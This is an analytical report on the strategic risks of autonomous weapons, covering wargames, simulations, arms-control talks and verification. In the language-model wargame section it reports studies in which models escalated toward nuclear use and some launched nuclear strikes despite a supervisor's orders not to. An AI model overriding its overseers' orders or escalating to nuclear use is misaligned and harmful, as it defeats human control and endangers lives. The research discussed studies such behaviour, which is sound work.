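In an agent-based simulation, each drone, ship and commander is a small program with its own rules, and researchers can run the same standoff thousands of times while changing one rule. But the results depend on rules that someone had to assume.

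In the earlier exchange between swarms, software takes three seconds to reply and operators take a minute. Suppose leaders need five minutes to stop the exchange. If each strike provokes 0.8 strikes in return on average, the exchange dies out after about five strikes in both cases, so autonomy makes almost no difference to the damage. If each strike provokes 1.2, the remotely operated drones will have made about ten strikes by the time leaders step in, while the autonomous drones will have had time for 100 rounds and will probably have run out of ammunition. Speed therefore matters much more in the simulation when replies grow than when they shrink. The researcher sets the rate of reply, so the simulation can't be used to predict which rate a real navy would choose.

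Field trials avoid some of these assumptions. An army could fly the same drones over the same range with dummy targets and simulated warheads, sometimes letting software fire and sometimes requiring a pilot to order each attack. This would test the second and third claims well. For the third, the army should count days rather than drones, because drones with the same fault fail together. If ten or more wrong attacks happen on 1% of days with pilots and 5% without, the army would need about 280 days in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could shorten the trial by choosing difficult conditions, but it would then learn less about ordinary ones.

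Time is also fairly easy to measure. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a planning exercise in which two staff groups of 16 officer-students used AI to play through their plans. They completed nine turns in less than three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two each. The nine turns seem to be a total for both groups, which would make about four and a half per group. The exercise involved planning software, not weapons, but a clash between drones could be timed the same way.

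Field trials can't show how a frightened government would respond, because everyone involved knows that the missiles are simulated and that colleagues are playing the enemy.

### RAND's tactical wargame

One published wargame compared remotely operated weapons with autonomous ones. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to represent a battle between a company of American troops and Russian forces. They rewrote its rules and combat statistics to give robotic vehicles realistic strengths and weaknesses, including vulnerability to jamming.

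The participants played two games. According to Keller (2021), in *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, people controlled the American robotic vehicles remotely in one game, while in the other, set in the 2030s, the vehicles were fully autonomous. This is the right comparison for our question because neither kind of robotic vehicle has a crew and the Russian side had conventional armoured vehicles both times.

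Tarraf and colleagues found that, compared with both autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages that an enemy could easily exploit. For example, destroying the crewed control vehicles in effect disabled the robots that depended on them. Players used the robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance, and often openly as bait.

The games measured how well the vehicles fought and how commanders chose to use them. They could not measure escalation because the two sides were already at war when play began. Each kind of game was played only once, so we also can't separate the effect of the vehicles from the players' luck or from what they had learned in the other game. Because the researchers wrote the rules for how each vehicle fights, the autonomous vehicles' advantage partly reflects what the researchers expected of them. The researchers presented the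 games mainly as a way for soldiers and engineers to work out what a future vehicle should be able to do.

The result is still indirectly relevant to strategic risk. A commander who can lose a whole group of remotely operated vehicles to one hit on a control vehicle has a strong reason to let the robots act alone. A test of the first claim could use the RAND design but start earlier, in a standoff where neither side has fired, and record whether fighting starts and how far it spreads.

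### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play hundreds of games in the time that people need for one, so researchers have begun to use them as players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example in which models ran eight imaginary nations. Each nation could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. All five models tested escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, even from a neutral start. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes despite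 a supervisor's orders not to.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the action was accidental.

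At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

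The rules of the game seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. League and Dawson had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and the models avoided war even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so they don't claim to know which difference was responsible.

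Another explanation, from Panda and Reddie, is that models learn from a literature with a lot about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same model behaved so differently in different games.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (August 2026) asked eight models to recommend one option from a fixed list in each of 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised, added sentences that raised the stakes, shuffled the options and put every question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

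The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The country a model advised affected the nuclear share more than the added sentences did. Averaged across models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. But a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in only some runs.

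This rate is per decision and Payne's 95% is per game, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two leaders choosing each turn, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The number of decisions could explain a large part of the gap. The rest may come from Payne's models having an opponent to beat, whereas those in the benchmark only gave advice.

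None of these studies tests a weapon's effect on a crisis. The researchers put a language model in the president's place and vary the model, the country or the rules. If all the drones in Payne's scenarios became crewed bombers, the study would still measure how a language model behaves when it has to decide on war. That behavior matters if governments let such models advise them, but by the comparison rule the danger comes from the advice. In a flash war, by contrast, the software that fires only has to match a pattern and follow a rule for returning fire, without weighing surrender or national prestige.

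*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) does not directly test the third claim, although it counts attacks on civilian targets. In 90 simulated crises, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models picked these targets from a list that described them correctly, so their bad decisions were not identification errors like a drone mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

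Researchers could instead hold the model constant and vary the weapon. In Payne's game, for example, they could tell the opponent in half the games that an autonomous drone caused an accident, and in the rest that a human pilot did. This would show how that model reacts, but applying the result to people would require evidence that the model resembles them in this respect. The existing evidence is discouraging. In *Human vs. Machine*, older models matched the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions, but telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. Running more games would make the result more precise but would not remove the model's bias, which, as League and Dawson point out, is the same in every run. Finding that bias requires comparing the model with something outside it.

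### An experiment that varies only autonomy

A test of the first claim could use about as many people as *Human vs. Machine* did. Suppose 212 officers and officials form 53 groups of four, with two people commanding each side. Each side has 20 armed drones and one crewed ship in a disputed strait. The drones have the same sensors, recognition software and chance of hitting what they aim at. At some point the software on one side reports an attack that isn't happening.

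In half the games, the software proposes each shot and waits for a commander to order it. In the other half, it fires by itself. Before every game, the commanders set limits on the software, such as whether it may target the crewed ship and how many shots it may propose or fire for each shot it detects. Crew risk, precision and the numbers of drones and people are then the same in both kinds of game. If the commanders reject a mistaken target that the software would have attacked, that is an effect of human control rather than a flaw in the design.

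A crisis might also be affected by whether each side believes the enemy's drones are autonomous. To test this, the researchers could give each side an intelligence report that describes the enemy's drones as autonomous in half the games and as remotely operated in the rest, regardless of the truth. Players would know that the reports can be wrong. Each group would play all four combinations of actual and reported mode in random order, which would take an afternoon, so an unusually aggressive group would affect both sides of the comparison equally.

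The main outcome is whether anyone hits a crewed ship within 30 minutes of the false alarm. If that happens in 20% of games when people order each shot and 40% when software fires alone, researchers need about 78 games in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This design provides 106 in each mode. If the observed rates were both 20%, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −11 to +11 points. That would refute the claim of a 20-point increase but would not rule out a 5-point increase, which would take well over ten times as many games to detect.

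Players would soon learn to expect a false alarm. The researchers should vary its timing and appearance and add a fifth game with a real attack, so that holding fire isn't always the right answer. They should also run a few trial games first. If nearly every trial ended in a strike on a ship because of the players' bias towards action, the games could hardly show whether autonomy made strikes more likely, and the scenario would need to be calmer. Language models would be useful for finding gaps in the rules before 212 people play.

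The limits that commanders set would also be a result. If most of them forbid the software to fire at crewed ships, the claim could fail the test because commanders are cautious, even if machine speed would be dangerous under looser rules. A second round, in which the researchers impose looser rules on everyone, would show whether the commanders' caution explains the failure.

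## Do existing and proposed rules address the strategic risk?

Governments are already discussing rules for autonomous weapons, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 member states. Its full title refers to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". Its five protocols cover landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. Governments adopted each one because of the harm these weapons do to the people they strike or to civilians nearby.

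A weapon can pass tests of this kind and still start a war. For example, an autonomous drone might sink a rival's warship in the open sea during a crisis. Because the target is military and no civilians are near it, there are few grounds for objecting to the attack under humanitarian law, the part of international law that governs how armies fight. That law also applies only in armed conflict, so it provides little guidance on what a drone on a disputed border may do before a war.

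### The draft rules

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of that December, does not mention stability, escalation or crises. It would prohibit inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons, and any use whose effects the attacker can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.

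Some of the draft's provisions would reduce strategic risk anyway. Under the draft, states should limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates and how many attacks it may make on its own, and should make sure that it can be deactivated in time. In the earlier example, two swarms answer every strike with two more, so the tenth reply consists of about 1,000 strikes. If each side's software could make only ten attacks, the exchange would end with the fourth reply, after 20 strikes in all. But 20 strikes could still sink a crewed ship, and the draft lets each state choose its own limit. A government thinking only about civilians might set a very high limit for a swarm at sea, where few civilians are present.

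The group adopted a weaker text in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final version leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, had defended the wording on predictability and traceability as a way to enforce the ban on indiscriminate attacks. These cuts also matter for strategic risk, because rival states have as much reason as civilians to fear an unpredictable weapon, and the wider body of law includes the UN Charter, which restricts when states may use force.

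The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. This would protect soldiers trying to surrender and civilians that software might mistake for soldiers. But it would leave the risk of a flash war unchanged, because the ban would allow two rival swarms that attack only ships, radars and each other, and those swarms could still start one.

### The November 2026 review conference

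Before the CCW's review conference in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. However, the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the talks. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

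*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty advocate's viewpoint. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, under the proposed text, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

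The expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

The outcome of the negotiations may matter less for strategic risk than the argument over it suggests, because even a binding version of the December draft would have dealt with escalation only indirectly. Some supporters of a treaty do raise the subject. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that Austria spoke of a fundamental impact on peace and security at a preparatory meeting in September. But the November bargaining was mostly about whether the rules would be binding.

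### Why some states oppose a treaty

Russia told the September meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for preventive bans. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to prevent, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States also thought existing law sufficient. In September, American diplomats asked for more time to work out how that law applies.

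India pointed out that states face different security conditions, and it did not want to stigmatise new technology. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data.

One can at least argue that existing law is enough to address individual harm. But it doesn't address strategic risk, because humanitarian law has no rule about how close two armed swarms may come to each other in peacetime. A state could reasonably reply that such rules belong in another forum, but it should then be willing to discuss them there.

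India's objection is more serious. A country that gives up a weapon while its rival keeps it may become easier to attack, which could make war more likely. A treaty to reduce strategic risk therefore has to include the rivals whose weapons cause the risk, or at least both sides of one rivalry.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the UN General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. But a treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers would do more to reduce harm to individuals than to prevent escalation between those powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, but many other countries destroyed their stocks, which protected people living near former battlefields. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear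 weapons also went ahead without the major powers. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it has done little to change relations between those states.

### Measures aimed at strategic risk

Governments could reduce strategic risk without banning autonomous weapons. Most of the measures below are confidence-building measures or have precedents among such measures, and each would address a different way that autonomous weapons could create that risk.

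| Measure | What it would make less likely | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement | Escalation after one side misreads the other's manoeuvres | A deliberate attack |
| Limits on armed swarms near borders | Flash war and surprise attack | Attacks by drones hidden near their targets |
| Ban on attacking nuclear forces with conventional weapons | A rush to launch nuclear weapons before losing them | A government breaking its promise |
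| Human control of nuclear launch | Nuclear launch by faulty software | Fighting between conventional weapons |
| Notice of tests | Mistaking a test for an attack | Secret improvements to software |

In 2021 the Center for a New American Security proposed an agreement for autonomous systems modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies. The 1972 agreement forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also required them to signal their intentions and give notice of dangerous exercises, and the two navies met every year to discuss incidents. Programmers would have to turn the new rules, such as a minimum distance from foreign ships, into code. The two sides could publish that distance without revealing how their weapons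 recognise targets.

Limits on armed swarms near borders would give people time to intervene. If two rivals each kept theirs 30 km from a shared border, a drone flying at 100 km/h would need 36 minutes to reach the other swarm. Such a limit is harder to agree on at sea, where the rivals may dispute the border. It also would not have stopped Operation Spiderweb, because its drones took off from trucks inside Russia.

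A rule like this can reduce strategic risk without reducing harm to individuals. Suppose two nuclear powers withdraw their swarms from the border and send the same drones to opposite sides of a civil war in a third country, far from their own forces. Their armies are less likely to start a war with each other by accident, but the drones may kill as many people as before, or more.

A ban on attacking nuclear forces has a partial precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors. The two countries exchange lists of these sites every January. Missile submarines and mobile launchers are harder to protect this way because they rely on staying hidden. Drones could be programmed to recognise launchers and avoid them, but an army could use the same software to hunt launchers. Barring drones from certain zones is safer, at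 least for fixed sites such as silos and early-warning radars. Guided missiles and piloted drones threaten the same sites, so the ban should cover them too.

States have found it easier to make a narrower commitment to human control of nuclear launch. According to the White House's account, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses the automatic launch systems in the British survey experiments, but it does not address the risk of two conventional swarms starting a war. A leader who authorises 20 officers in advance to launch nuclear weapons would also still comply.

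In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Similar notice of autonomous weapons tests and exercises could keep a navy from mistaking a rival's swarm exercise for an attack. It would do less to slow an arms race, because companies can test most changes to targeting software in simulation, where rivals can't see them.

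The United States told the September meeting that voluntary exchanges on how states apply humanitarian law would build confidence. Such exchanges might help, but they would reveal more about how a military protects civilians than about when its ships fire automatically.

### The American and Chinese statements

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while the Geneva conference was still in session. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

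Taken literally, the first version would restrict even a ship's automatic missile defence. The second would allow a commander to launch a swarm that chose all its own targets, because a human had launched the operation. It would also do little about a flash war, which can start without a human ordering an operation.

China's written account is less specific than either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons, so it doesn't confirm the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that agreement would work.

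Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the measures the two governments put in writing after their September summit, including a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. It also reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". These are modest steps, and it is unclear from the list whether the channel covers weapons. If it does, it could help each government decide, after two swarms have clashed, whether the other intended the clash. But a phone call can't interrupt a 12-second exchange, so the channel would work best together with limits on how close the swarms may come to each other.

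### Verification

A country that signs an agreement on autonomous weapons will want to know whether its rival complies. Satellites can count missile silos, and under New START inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. But an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely operated one by a single software setting, and an army could install different software soon after an inspection. Few armies would let inspectors examine the code anyway, since it might show an enemy how to fool the weapon.

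Altmann and Sauer suggest checking attacks instead of weapons. Armies would keep a sealed electronic record of each attack, which inspectors could later examine to see whether a person had ordered the strike. The record could include what the operator saw and when he or she gave the order. To seal it, the army could calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send only the hash to an international body. The record itself would stay secret unless a suspicious attack led to an investigation. The army would then hand it over, and inspectors would recalculate the hash to check that no one had changed the file.

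The times in the records would also help inspectors judge whether a human was in control. If one operator approved 120 attacks in ten minutes, an average of five seconds each, inspectors could reasonably doubt that this was human control in any useful sense.

The hash proves only that nobody changed the record after it was sealed. An army could seal a false record or leave an attack out, though a missing record would look suspicious if the victim could show whose drone it was. The system would also depend on traceability, which the expert group dropped from its final text.

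The greater weakness for strategic risk is that a record can show that a person ordered an attack only once the attack has happened, while a captain facing an unfamiliar drone needs to know beforehand whether it will fire by itself. Records could still help prevent a war if a government quickly released one that showed a malfunction. But the government might hesitate, because the same record could prove that it had broken the treaty.

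Rules about behaviour, such as an incidents agreement or a limit on operations near borders, are easier to verify than a ban on autonomy. A navy can use radar to check whether a drone has come closer than an agreement allows, without knowing whether a pilot or a program is steering it. But a drone can keep its distance until the moment it attacks, so these rules protect better against accidents than against a planned surprise attack.
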